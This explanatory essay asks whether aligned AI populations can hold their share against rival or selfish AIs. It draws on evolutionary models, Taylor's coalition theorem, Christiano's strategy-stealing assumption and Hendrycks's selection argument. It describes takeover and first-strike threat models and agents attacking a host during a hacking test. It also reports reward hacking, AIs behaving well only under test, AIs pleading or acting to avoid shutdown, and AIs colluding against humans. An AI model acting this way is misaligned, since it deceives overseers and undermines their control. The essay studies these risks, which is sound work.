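# Can favoured AI systems outcompete their rivals?

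## What it means for one population of AIs to outcompete another

Companies, governments and private users run growing numbers of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents need computing power, money to pay for it, and people or other programs willing to deal with them, all of which are limited. An AI population is a set of running systems that share an origin or traits and can grow or shrink in number or resources. One population outcompetes another when its share of these resources keeps rising and the other's falls as a result.

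Suppose one company's agents hold 99% of the relevant resources and are aligned, meaning that they act as the people responsible for them intend. A rival population holds the other 1%. Perhaps a criminal group stole a model and stripped out its restrictions, a hostile government built its own, or some of the company's agents drifted from their original aims. The company's agents are the favoured AIs here because the company and its customers want them to prevail. Which AIs are favoured depends on whose preferences are considered, since a competitor may have its own perfectly aligned agents.

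Whether the 99% is safe depends on three questions that people often conflate. The first is whether rivals can enter at all. To do so they need a foothold, which is a population large and secure enough to replace its losses and grow. A stolen model that its thieves cannot afford to run never gains one. The second is whether rivals, once present, grow faster than the favoured systems. The third is whether the favoured systems stay aligned as they multiply, through new versions, new instructions and new surroundings. A company could shut out every intruder and still end up with all of the resources in the hands of agents that no longer do what it wants. Evidence on one question may not answer the others. For example, a demonstration that a model can copy itself to another machine is evidence about entry, but the copies might still grow more slowly than the systems around them.

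### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known summary of what natural selection requires, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) takes as its starting point. Selection needs variation (individuals differ in form and behaviour), differences in fitness (the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates), and inheritance (the success of parents correlates with the success of their offspring). Fitness here means the rate at which a type of system gains copies or resources relative to others. A consistent difference in fitness, called a selection pressure, makes some traits more common over time. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them directly to AI. How they work in practice depends on how an AI system passes on its traits.

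The simplest way for a model to reproduce is for its weights to be copied. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model behaves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a model that reproduces only in this way replicates but cannot evolve, because exact copies give selection no variation to act on. That is true of a single line of copies, but two different lines can still compete, and the 1% could displace the 99% without any change to either model's weights. Exact copying is somewhat reassuring on the third question, because it preserves any alignment that is in the weights, though the same weights may behave differently in a setting that their developers never tested.

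Fine-tuning, the further training of a copy on chosen examples, produces descendants that resemble their parent but differ from it in ways that are rarely accidental. Hintze's experiments suggest that accidental changes would work badly. The study used tiny language models, of about 1.2 million parameters, that could only write out the program that trains their successor. Errors in the writing served as mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the others had errors that left them unable to reproduce. Hintze then padded the program with comments, text that a computer copies but never executes, so that a harmless error could survive. In one mutant the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

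Developers choose how to change AI systems, increasingly with help from AI. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that a designed successor may have little in common with its parent after a single generation. As a result, average fitness in Harris's model need not rise without further assumptions, contrary to a familiar expectation about evolution, and it can fall towards zero if each program designs a worse one. Deliberate design can preserve alignment better than blind mutation would, but it can also remove alignment in a single step.

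An agent's behaviour depends on its weights and on text, including instructions, notes from earlier work and messages from other agents. Text is very easy to copy. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on evolution in AI, calls it Lamarckian when later models or agents inherit learned improvements, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. Agents can pass on mistakes in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through an improvised message board. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, draws on the published investigations and finds no sign that the agents made full copies of themselves, but their notes spread. An early agent posted its findings along with a mistaken account of how the test was scored, and its successors accepted the mistake.

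The boundary between populations is therefore less firm than in the 99-to-1 picture. Two agents with identical weights can belong to different populations if one has picked up the other side's instructions, and a rival can grow by converting the company's agents as well as by copying its own. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, notes that developers train later models on material that includes text written by earlier ones, so a system might in principle also inherit a trait from one with which it shares no weights.

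### Selection among AIs and selection among firms

An AI system's fitness currently depends heavily on people. Harris defines it as the computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants. Most of those humans work for firms, which also compete with one another, so selection acts on firms as well as on AI systems.

An AI developer and its models need not succeed or fail together. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, the web browser that Microsoft gave up in 2022 in favour of Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft came through the contest in good health, even though its old browser did not survive and a competitor's design spread within the company. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its customers and data centres while replacing one kind of model with another. Or the developer could fail while others who had licensed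 or copied its model continued to use it.

The difference matters for the favoured AIs because the two processes select for different things. Selection among firms depends on costs, prices, management and access to capital, so a firm that spends heavily on safety may lose ground even if customers like its models best. Selection among AIs depends on whatever gets a system run, copied or imitated, within a firm as much as between firms. The company's market share is therefore weak evidence of how aligned AIs are faring, whether it falls or holds steady. If it falls, for example, the winner may be another firm with equally well-aligned agents.

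### How long a small advantage takes

The standard way to put growth into mathematics is the replicator equation, which Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, write as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. A type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. A type with below-average fitness loses share even if its numbers are growing.

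With only two populations, the equation becomes dx/dt = d·x(1 − x), where x is the rival's share of resources and d is the rival's monthly growth rate minus that of the favoured AIs. If d stays constant, the ratio of rival to favoured resources, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially at rate d. It starts at 1/99 and reaches 1, which is parity, after ln(99)/d months. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, parity takes about 46 months if d is 0.1 (roughly 10% a month) and about 230 months if d is 0.02.

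| Rival's monthly advantage d | Months to a 10% share | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.02 | 120 | 230 | 340 |

At the higher rate, the rival takes two years to grow from 1% to 10%, and anyone watching only the shares will see little to worry about in that time. The starting share matters less than one might expect. A rival that starts at 0.01% needs 92 months to catch up at the same rate, only twice as long as one that starts at 1%. The favoured systems can lose even while they grow. If they grow at 5% a month and a rival starting at 1% grows at 15%, they will have about ten times their original resources when the rival catches up.

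These figures assume that d stays constant for 230 months, or about nineteen years, which is hard to believe of any particular AI model. It is better to think of d as the average advantage of one line of successive models over another. Harris's analysis supports this reading. In its mathematical model, long-run success depends on how well a program's whole lineage designs its successors, and a program with high fitness today may still start a line that dies out. The company could also respond, for instance by cutting the rival off from customers or computing power, and if this made d negative, the rival's share would fall back.

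The replicator equation covers only one of the three questions. A type whose share is zero stays at zero, so the equation does not explain how a rival first arrives. Even a rival with an advantage may fail while its share is small, because chance has a large effect in finite populations. Nowak and colleagues note that a newcomer with an advantage is not certain to take over, and that one with a disadvantage sometimes does.

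The equation also assumes that offspring are the same type as their parents, so it leaves out any loss of alignment. The Price equation, a more general formula that Harris derives for biological evolution, accounts for such losses. It splits the change in the average of any trait into two terms. One measures how closely the trait is associated with fitness, and the other measures how far offspring differ on average from their parents. The second term alone can make a population less aligned. Suppose that 1% of the aligned systems lose their alignment each month, that none regains it, and that aligned and unaligned systems grow equally fast. After 69 months, half of the company's population will have lost its alignment, even with no outside rival and no selection pressure. Every system that loses its alignment is also a possible rival inside the company's own computers, so failure on the third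 question can mean that the first has to be answered again.

### When success depends on how common a type is

So far d has been the same whether the rival held 1% or 60%. Nowak and colleagues call this constant selection and contrast it with frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. Frequency dependence is likely wherever agents interact. For example, an agent that relies on partners of its own kind does badly when its kind is rare.

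Now suppose that both populations profit only from dealings with their own kind, and that the favoured AIs give half of their proceeds to people while the rival spends everything on expansion. The rival's monthly growth rate might then be 0.1 times its share, and the favoured AIs' rate 0.05 times theirs. When the rival holds 1%, it grows by 0.1% a month against almost 5% for the favoured AIs, and its share halves about every 14 months. At equal shares the rival grows faster, at 5% a month against 2.5%. The tipping point is a rival share of one third, below which the rival dies out and above which it takes over completely. Chassang's model of trading agents has this form, with the tipping point at (1 − s)/(2 − s), where s is the fraction of output that the aligned agents send to humans.

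The spread of a type that starts out rare is called an invasion, and a population that can drive out any rare variant is evolutionarily stable. In this example, each population is stable against the other, so the starting share determines who wins. A rival with a constant advantage would eventually win from any starting share, and a larger share would only make it win sooner. Here, a few stolen copies would die out, but a government that started with 40% of the world's computing power would win with the same kind of AI. The selfish type loses whenever it is rare, but it wins from two thirds of all possible starting shares, which biologists would call the larger basin of attraction.

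Frequency dependence can also help a rare type. Agents that cheat trusting partners do best when nearly everyone is trusting, and each new cheat leaves fewer victims for the rest. If the rival's advantage began at 0.1 and fell to zero as its share reached 30%, its share would settle there and neither side would eliminate the other. A measurement of d at one mix of types can therefore be badly wrong for another. For example, showing that a lone selfish agent fails among aligned ones does not show that a thousand selfish agents would fail too.

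Writers hold four main positions on what will actually happen. Some hold that an aligned majority can keep its share, because aligned AIs can do as much with the same resources as unaligned ones. Others, including Hendrycks, expect selection to favour selfish systems, because limits on what an AI will do to spread itself tend to slow its spread. A third group argues that people decide which AIs multiply, and will keep copying the systems that serve them and switching off the ones that do not. The fourth position is that competition itself has to be restricted, because while it continues, even a small disadvantage from alignment can add up to defeat.

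## The view that an aligned majority can keep its share

Suppose the favoured AIs hold 99% of the relevant resources and a rival holds the other 1%. The people behind the favoured AIs can divide their resources into 99 parts, each as large as the rival's holding. If each part does as well with its resources as the rival does, each of the hundred holdings should end up with 1% on average, so the majority should keep its 99%.

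In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor proves a version of this claim for a class of simple games. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asks how well it applies to a world where people with aligned AI compete against AI systems that serve other ends.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide one unit of something valuable among the players. No share is negative, and the shares may depend on facts that none of the players knows. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is the rule they use to choose, which may involve chance.

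Taylor's main result is that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows everyone else's policy. With k = 100, for example, a coalition with 99% of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99%. The remaining players can be treated as one rival coalition, with at most 1/k of the players. The majority forms k − 1 groups, each the size of the rival, and may have some players left over. Each group independently chooses its actions using the rival's policy. The rival is then one of k groups with the same size and policy, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share, which can't exceed 1/k. The majority gets everything the rival doesn't.

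The majority can copy a rival's policy without understanding why it works. If the policy suits some fact about the world that the majority has overlooked, the majority still gains the advantage by copying it.

Smaller majorities get a weaker guarantee. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one group the size of a 40% rival, so the theorem guarantees it only half, and in some games it can't get more. One example is a variant of a game that readers proposed in response to Taylor's result. Five players start with a fifth of the unit each and pick red or blue. Each player in the larger group then gives a tenth of the unit to each player in the smaller group. If two allies always pick different colours, there will be one of them in each group. When the players split three to two, the allies finish with 0.5 and 0. When they split four to one, the allies finish with 0.6 and 0.1. Either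 way, the other three players, a majority, get no more than half. The gap between a majority's size and its guaranteed share becomes negligible as the majority approaches 99%.

A large majority can still lose everything, because the theorem is about expected shares. In a winner-takes-all contest among a hundred equal groups, 99 of them aligned, the majority's expected share is 99%, but the rival has a 1% chance of taking everything.

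Some games allow a majority to do far better than its share. Taylor describes one in which the whole unit goes to the players who chose the most popular action. If a majority secretly agrees on one action out of a million, outsiders have almost no chance of guessing it and get almost nothing. A spy would ruin this plan, and Taylor points out that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. The 99 groups are less vulnerable to spying, because each needs to keep secrets only among its own members, and it has no more members than the rival.

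A player in the theorem can copy an action exactly, but for real competitors the best way to gain resources depends on where they are and what they already have. A plan that suits a rival hiding on hacked servers abroad may make no sense for a company with its own data centres. The company would have to work out how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and then apply the same method to its own. Taylor leaves open how anyone could do this.

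### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is meant to fill this gap. The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is resources and power that their holders can later use for any purpose they choose.

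The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, can plan for that from the start, but humans need to hold on to money, computing power and political standing until they have decided what to do with them. The assumption would fail if keeping these options open were a serious handicap. Christiano doubts that it is, because most ways of gaining influence involve resources that are useful for almost anything. For example, an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and hold the profits for humans.

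Humans can ignore strategies that don't build up influence. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's argument, gives the example of an AI that gains 10% of all power and spends it on paperclips. Humans have lost that 10%, but the paperclips don't threaten the other 90%.

Taylor's theorem also requires a fixed total. Christiano thinks the long-run total is close to fixed because it depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Reaching them a few decades earlier would add little because stars change so slowly. If he is right, today's decisions mainly affect how the total is divided, unless they lead to extinction.

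A majority can copy a minority's strategy by dividing its resources, so a side with 99 units can act as 99 separate groups of one. A minority often has too few resources to copy the majority's strategy. Some strategies also work better for whichever side is more common. For example, Chassang's trading agents profit only when they trade with their own kind.

Other strategies don't depend on resources. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. Members with other values can't copy a manoeuvre that works only for their opponents, though a large enough group might replace the parliament with a fairer one.

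A majority can do more than copy its rival. Christiano expects a large coalition of humans to stop a minority from doing harm, not just keep pace with it. For example, the company and its allies could refuse to sell computing power to the rival or get a court to shut it down. The symmetry argument gives a minimum for how well the majority can do when such measures are unavailable or don't work.

### How a majority could lose its power

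Humans currently hold all of the power, so AI systems could end up with nearly all of it only if humans lost it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* divides this loss into two steps. In the first, people mistakenly hand over some power that they can't recover. For instance, they might let an AI make high-level decisions, then find that it pursues some other goal and doesn't stop when told to. The essay compares this to putting money into a Ponzi scheme. Someone who loses half of their savings this way still has the other half, so the mistake alone doesn't leave the majority with nothing.

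The second step is that the AI's power grows faster than people's. In the essay's example, an investor accidentally gives $50 out of $100 to a competing firm, which triples its money every year while the investor only doubles theirs. After five years the firm has 88% of the combined wealth, and after ten, 98%. The strategy-stealing argument is meant to rule out this second step. An investor who has $900,000 left after losing $100,000 to a competitor can set up nine funds of $100,000 and run each the way the competitor runs its own.

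This works only if the investor can find out what the competitor is doing and do it too. Hedge funds hide their methods, and even a known method may require skills the investor lacks, such as the engineering needed to train a machine learning model on market data. According to the essay, more knowledge can partly make up for less skill, and vice versa. An investor with the competitor's exact code and data could get by without engineers, and a very capable investor might need no more instruction than "make money". Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models, could therefore be useful, according to the essay. The better people understand how an AI arrives at its plans, the more easily they can use the same thinking for their own purposes.

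The argument does not rule out people giving their resources to an unaligned AI, and they could do so many times. In the discussion below his post, Christiano worries that people might do this because it seems like a good idea at the time. Repeated gifts would gradually shrink the majority's share, just as a steady loss of alignment would, even if the majority's AI grew as fast as its rival throughout.

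### Where the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Several concern people, who are easy to kill, open to persuasion, more cautious than a reckless AI, and likely to hold different values from one generation to the next. Others involve institutions that pursue their own agendas, and the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations. Four others (unsolved alignment, threats, coordination and spending on the present) bear directly on whether the two sides have equally good strategies.

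After going through the list, Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on while keeping the failures in mind. Under this assumption, alignment researchers only have to build an AI that gains flexible influence for people as effectively as an unaligned AI would gain it for itself. The AI doesn't have to know what is good for humanity. In a poll included in the post, 18 of 23 respondents gave a probability below 50% that the assumption is a good enough approximation to treat as true, and the median answer was 28%. The respondents were volunteers on a specialist forum, so the poll is weak evidence about whether the assumption holds, but it does show that people interested in the argument don't necessarily agree with it.

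#### Unsolved alignment

Christiano considers unsolved alignment the most important way this view could fail. If every sufficiently capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy, but only for someone who wanted paperclips. The majority would have the same hardware as that rival but no way to use it for its own goals.

Alignment could also be possible but carry an alignment tax, a loss of speed, capability or resources that comes from making or keeping a system aligned. Each of the 99 groups would then be a little less effective than the rival. If the tax lowered their growth rate even slightly, the rival's share would rise year after year, and Taylor's symmetry would no longer protect the majority.

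The position therefore depends on how the 99-to-1 world comes about. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's post, agrees that humans would probably keep at least 99% if they had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting among themselves. But Shah usually worries about futures in which developers deploy their systems without solving alignment, and he expects unaligned AIs to hold most of the resources in those futures. The 99-to-1 picture fits better if AI develops gradually, most developers align their systems, and a few unaligned systems appear through accident or malice.

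#### Threats to destroy what the majority values

Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50% of the world. If it refuses, it keeps either 99% or nothing, so giving in is the better bet once the chance that the minority would carry out the threat exceeds about 49%. If the minority asks for only 10%, the threat can be less credible, because giving in is the better bet once that chance exceeds about 9%.

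The minority risks only its one unit for a chance to end up with 50, so the threat leaves it better off on average if the majority gives in more than one time in fifty. The majority can't use the same strategy, since it would risk 99 units to gain one. It could commit to never giving in to threats, but this would make threats pointless only if the minority believed it. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, but can imagine it being "a big deal".

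Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traces this failure to the assumption in Taylor's theorem that the total is fixed, whereas a threat of destruction works because the total can fall. A critic of the strategy-stealing argument illustrates this with a small game in which both sides have the same options. A and B compete for a prize that only one of them can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values a victory for B at 2, whereas B values a victory for A at 0. A moves first and can concede, pass, or press a button that gives A the win with 60% probability and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same choice. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

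On B's turn, pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5, so B would press it. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and conceding is worth 2. A therefore concedes, and B wins everything without anyone taking a risk. This result depends on A finding B's victory fairly acceptable, as might be true of two companies whose AIs each serve their own customers. If A saw no value in B's victory, it would press the button itself, with a 40% chance of ruin for both.

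#### Easier coordination among AIs

An AI with a simple, explicit goal may make deals more easily than people do. Two such AIs could work out a compromise between their goals, write it down and pursue it together. People who want flexible influence can't do this, because they don't yet know what they would be trading away, and they have to agree on how to govern whatever they produce jointly. The unaligned 1% might then act as one efficient coalition, while the other 99% can't form 99 equally efficient ones. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, with drawing attention to this failure.

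Christiano thinks that people have reasonable ways around the problem. One is a lottery in which, for example, a hundred people each put in one unit and a random winner controls the whole pool. The pool then has a single owner who can act decisively, and each person's expected influence is unchanged. The participants could also build up the pool first and draw later, which would give them time to grow wiser and strike bargains before anyone knew who had won. They could instead divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly, or give everyone a vote to block certain uses of them. Christiano acknowledges that such arrangements work best among people who trust one another and want broadly similar things. Dai is less optimistic and notes that coordination and governance could remain hard even in the long run. The efficiency of a large coalition limits how much the minority can gain, but a lasting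 difference in efficiency would compound as an alignment tax does.

#### Spending on the present

People care about more than the far future, so they may invest a smaller share of their resources in future influence than an AI does. If the AI invests everything and humans invest a tenth, humans put in 9.9 units to the AI's 1, and the AI ends up with 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the influence. Christiano rounds this to 10%. If humans invested only a hundredth, the AI would get about half.

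Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic argument intact and that the majority might reverse, for example by taxing savers. Whether the advantage occurs only once depends on who does the spending. If a tenth of human resources belong to people who save everything, those savings grow as fast as the AI's, and the AI's share stays at 9%. If everyone instead spends nine tenths of their returns each year, human resources grow at only a tenth of the AI's rate. With returns of 5% a year, the AI's resources grow at 5% and human resources at 0.5%, so an AI that starts with 1% catches up in about 100 years. Real economies contain both kinds of people, so some of the advantage would compound, but the committed savers would eventually own most of what humans own.

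Even a one-time loss may be serious. Dai calls Christiano's treatment of it "too glib", because people might, after careful thought, wish they had given the long term much more weight, and by then they would have lost much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he too worries about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future.

Scruples have a similar effect to spending. An AI that doesn't care how it gets resources can use methods that people would refuse to copy. Dai gives the example of an AI that gains an edge by running programs that suffer, and suggests that it might do so to prevent imitation. Christiano was unsure whether this is possible. In his post he accepts that strong preferences about methods would probably break the assumption, unless the majority could agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. However, he expects most human preferences to be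 compatible with defence and with gathering resources.

### Can an AI that defers to people plan as well as one that doesn't?

Many alignment researchers, including Christiano, want AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means that they leave people in control and accept correction. A corrigible AI tries to satisfy its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay informed and in charge, rather than pursue a long-term goal of its own. In comments on Christiano's post, Dai argues that such an AI can't compete with one that plans far ahead at a superhuman level. A user may not realise that some location, technology or reputation will be decisive in twenty years, and an AI that defers to the user will fail to secure it.

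Dai compares the situation to a game of chess against a superhuman program. A weak player may understand that the program is taking up better positions but can't tell which moves would produce equally good ones. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another program that plays to win, so the player no longer decides anything.

Christiano replied that he meant something broader by short-term preferences. An instruction to start a car company because the user has heard that car companies are profitable would be too narrow. A better example is an instruction to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, or to acquire influence that the user can direct later. Christiano also means what the user would prefer after reflection, not only what the user would say on the spot. A user who expects the rival's resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather the same kind,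 even if the user could not name them. At worst, an AI that understood nothing about its user could still look for strategies that serve a wide range of long-term goals.

Dai suspected that this reply used the same term in two senses. The AI's instructions appear to be narrow tasks that a user can check for the purpose of judging whether the AI is safe, but they include nearly any long-term plan for the purpose of judging whether it can compete. Christiano agreed that some of his earlier wording had been confusing but denied that it hid an important problem, and the exchange ended without agreement.

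Christiano's answer seems adequate on the narrow point about competitiveness. An AI told to gain flexible influence, and free to choose the means, has no obvious reason to plan worse than an equally able rival. But users can no longer judge its plans unaided, so their safety depends on the AI having correctly understood what they would want on reflection. Christiano hopes that people could judge the plans with help from other AI systems, much as the chess player might ask a second program to explain the first one's moves. If this turned out to be slow, or worked only for simple plans, the majority would have to choose between keeping control of their AI systems and staying competitive.

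Dai pointed out that an AI that serves its user's considered preferences might resist being turned off if it believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that developers may want to make AI systems accept shutdown in all cases, in case the AI is wrong about what the user would want. This precaution is sensible, but it gives up some effectiveness for safety, which a rival doesn't have to do.

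### Hidden first strikes

Some readers of Christiano's post object that copying an opponent's strategy is useless if the opponent can win with a single blow. One of them imagines a duel between two equally fast gunmen. Once the first has fired, the second can see that shooting first was the winning strategy, but it is too late to copy it. Similarly, an unaligned AI, or a group of people with a powerful AI, could hide until it was ready and then kill almost everyone at once. The same reader thinks a group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of success because current technology so strongly favours attackers, but gives no calculation for this figure.

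The objection partly rests on a misunderstanding of the name, which comes from game theory. A strategy-stealing argument there applies to certain symmetric two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. It shows that the second player can't have a winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could use it. The argument doesn't involve watching the opponent and copying their moves. Christiano uses the term in the same way. The aligned AI can use whatever procedure the rival used to find its plan, so it doesn't need to observe the plan itself. Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name.

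The assumption is therefore that the majority has an equally good strategy available from the beginning. The duel doesn't contradict this, since the second gunman could have fired first. But a hidden first strike would, because the rival knows where the majority is before anyone acts. The majority may not know that the rival exists, in which case it can't strike first.

Suppose, though, that any group with 1% of the world's resources could eliminate everyone else. If all 99 human groups were as ready to strike as the rival, each of the hundred groups would have an equal chance of surviving. Humans would keep 99% of the influence in expectation, as Taylor's theorem predicts, but in nearly every case most of humanity would be dead. People unwilling to attack one another would leave the first strike to the rival. Their safety would then depend on finding the rival early or surviving its attack,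 and Christiano's argument doesn't show that they could do either.

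## The view that selection favours selfish AIs

Christiano assumes that the company's agents will keep serving the company and the rival's agents will keep serving something else, and he asks which side will gain more influence. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to change the company's own agents. He thinks firms will keep copying the versions that do best, and that those versions will tend to be selfish. If he is right, the company could keep every rival out and still lose its 99% to its own AI.

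Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic AIs, but he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

### Competition between firms and between militaries

AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, so Hendrycks considers it certain that selection will affect AI to some degree. Its strength depends on how many different AIs there are, how quickly they change and how fiercely their owners compete, and he expects all three to be high.

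He imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements. At first, employees check its work. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. It then replaces its detailed instructions with a general request for a campaign like the last successful one, and eventually it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A competitor that still pays people to make these decisions is slower and has higher costs. Armies may face even stronger pressure. Leaders who are certain they would lose a war without autonomous weapons may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

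Although people make all of these choices, Hendrycks doesn't find it useful to distinguish the process from natural selection by calling it artificial selection, like dog breeding. When a manager must choose the most competitive AI or go out of business, competition has in effect decided the outcome. As evidence that competition erodes safety, he points to the history of AI. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn for themselves and can do far more, but even their developers don't fully understand them. This history suggests that developers will give up a useful safety property to get better performance. It doesn't show that competition makes AI selfish, since a system that nobody fully understands may still do what its users want.

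### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information at the expense of others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An agent can be selfish in either sense without malice, and without even knowing that the others exist. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would leave fewer copies of itself and soon disappear.

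In an AI, the information might be weights, code or learned habits. Hendrycks's examples of selfish AIs include those that replace workers, those that a business can't switch off without serious disruption, those that plead with users to keep them running, and those that help people develop more capable but less understandable successors. A selfish AI in his sense doesn't have to hoard power or protect itself at all costs. An AI that sacrifices itself for its copies also counts as selfish, as does one that helps other AIs but not humans.

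Suppose one AI sales agent must never break the law, while another must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes when nobody is likely to notice. If it judges the risks well, it will earn at least as much, and firms will have more reason to copy it. Hendrycks thinks this process, taken to the extreme, could produce AIs that value their own spread above everything else, because any other value would put them at a disadvantage.

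He also argues that a population of altruists is unstable, because the first selfish agents can exploit everyone else. This isn't true of every population. In Chassang's model, for example, selfish agents die out when they are rare.

### Why cooperation may not extend to humans

Cooperation is common among animals and humans, so selection doesn't rule it out. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for cooperation and argues that each would lead AIs to cooperate with other AIs rather than with people.

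One explanation is reciprocity, in which an animal that helps others may receive help in return, either from the same individual or because it has gained a good reputation. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with group members that have failed to feed. But an AI gains from helping people only while they have something to offer it. Hendrycks compares how advanced AIs are likely to see humans with how humans see ravens, which people rarely cooperate with.

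Kinship can also favour helping. By the usual rule in biology, selection favours helping if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the loss to the helper. Copies of the same model are as closely related as possible, whereas humans and AIs share almost no inherited information, so kin selection would make AIs favour one another. Similarly, cooperative groups can defeat uncooperative ones, but if humans slow a group down, an all-AI group will defeat a mixed one.

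Some people hope that more intelligent AIs will also be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He doubts anyone should rely on all three being true. For example, an AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same resources.

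These arguments are strongest for AIs that no longer need people. Today's AI systems depend on humans for electricity, hardware and permission to run, so the argument from reciprocity doesn't yet rule out cooperation with them.

### Hendrycks's remedies and their limits

Hendrycks proposes several ways to counter selection. He acknowledges that all of them have flaws, but hopes that together they will compensate for one another's.

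Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but an AI may learn to score well without doing what they intended. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but it got a high score. Tests can also reward deception. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise afterwards. Similarly, an AI that could recognise a test might behave well until its release, and developers would then copy it because it had passed.

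Developers could also inspect the AI's internal workings or add a separate module, an artificial conscience, that blocks harmful actions. Hendrycks thinks that honesty checks would help but that self-deception could defeat them. He cites a survey in which 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field. Similarly, an AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe could describe it honestly and pass an honesty check.

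Another proposal is for AIs to form, with human help, a coalition that stops any one of them from dominating the rest. The coalition would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against humans. Making AIs depend on people to spread could reduce this danger, but Hendrycks expects selection to favour AIs that escape this dependence. He therefore also wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to influence which AIs spread.

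### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded soon after the paper appeared, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked why he had reached such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many.

Cowen wanted any such model to include two features. The first is that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, as users did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least for a while. Cowen wouldn't want to hire a ruthless assistant and doubts that most people would. The second is the principal-agent contract, in which someone who can't watch an agent's work ties its reward to the results. In theory, this contract can get ideal work from an agent that doesn't mind risk.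 An agent that dislikes risk will do less, but often still a fair amount, and people may stop investing in an agent that does nothing useful.

Hendrycks says that being useful helps an AI spread, but that merely appearing useful does too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether buyers can tell the difference.

### A market in machines that copy themselves

The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, built a model in which the answer to this question determines the outcome. Each firm has one machine, which turns electricity into output and lasts for a single round of production. The machine's software is a single number, h. The machine first uses its output to build h new machines, if it has enough electricity, and turns the rest into goods for people. It installs its own software on every machine it builds. People can't change the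 software, but they control the limited supply of electricity, and each firm decides how much its machine gets.

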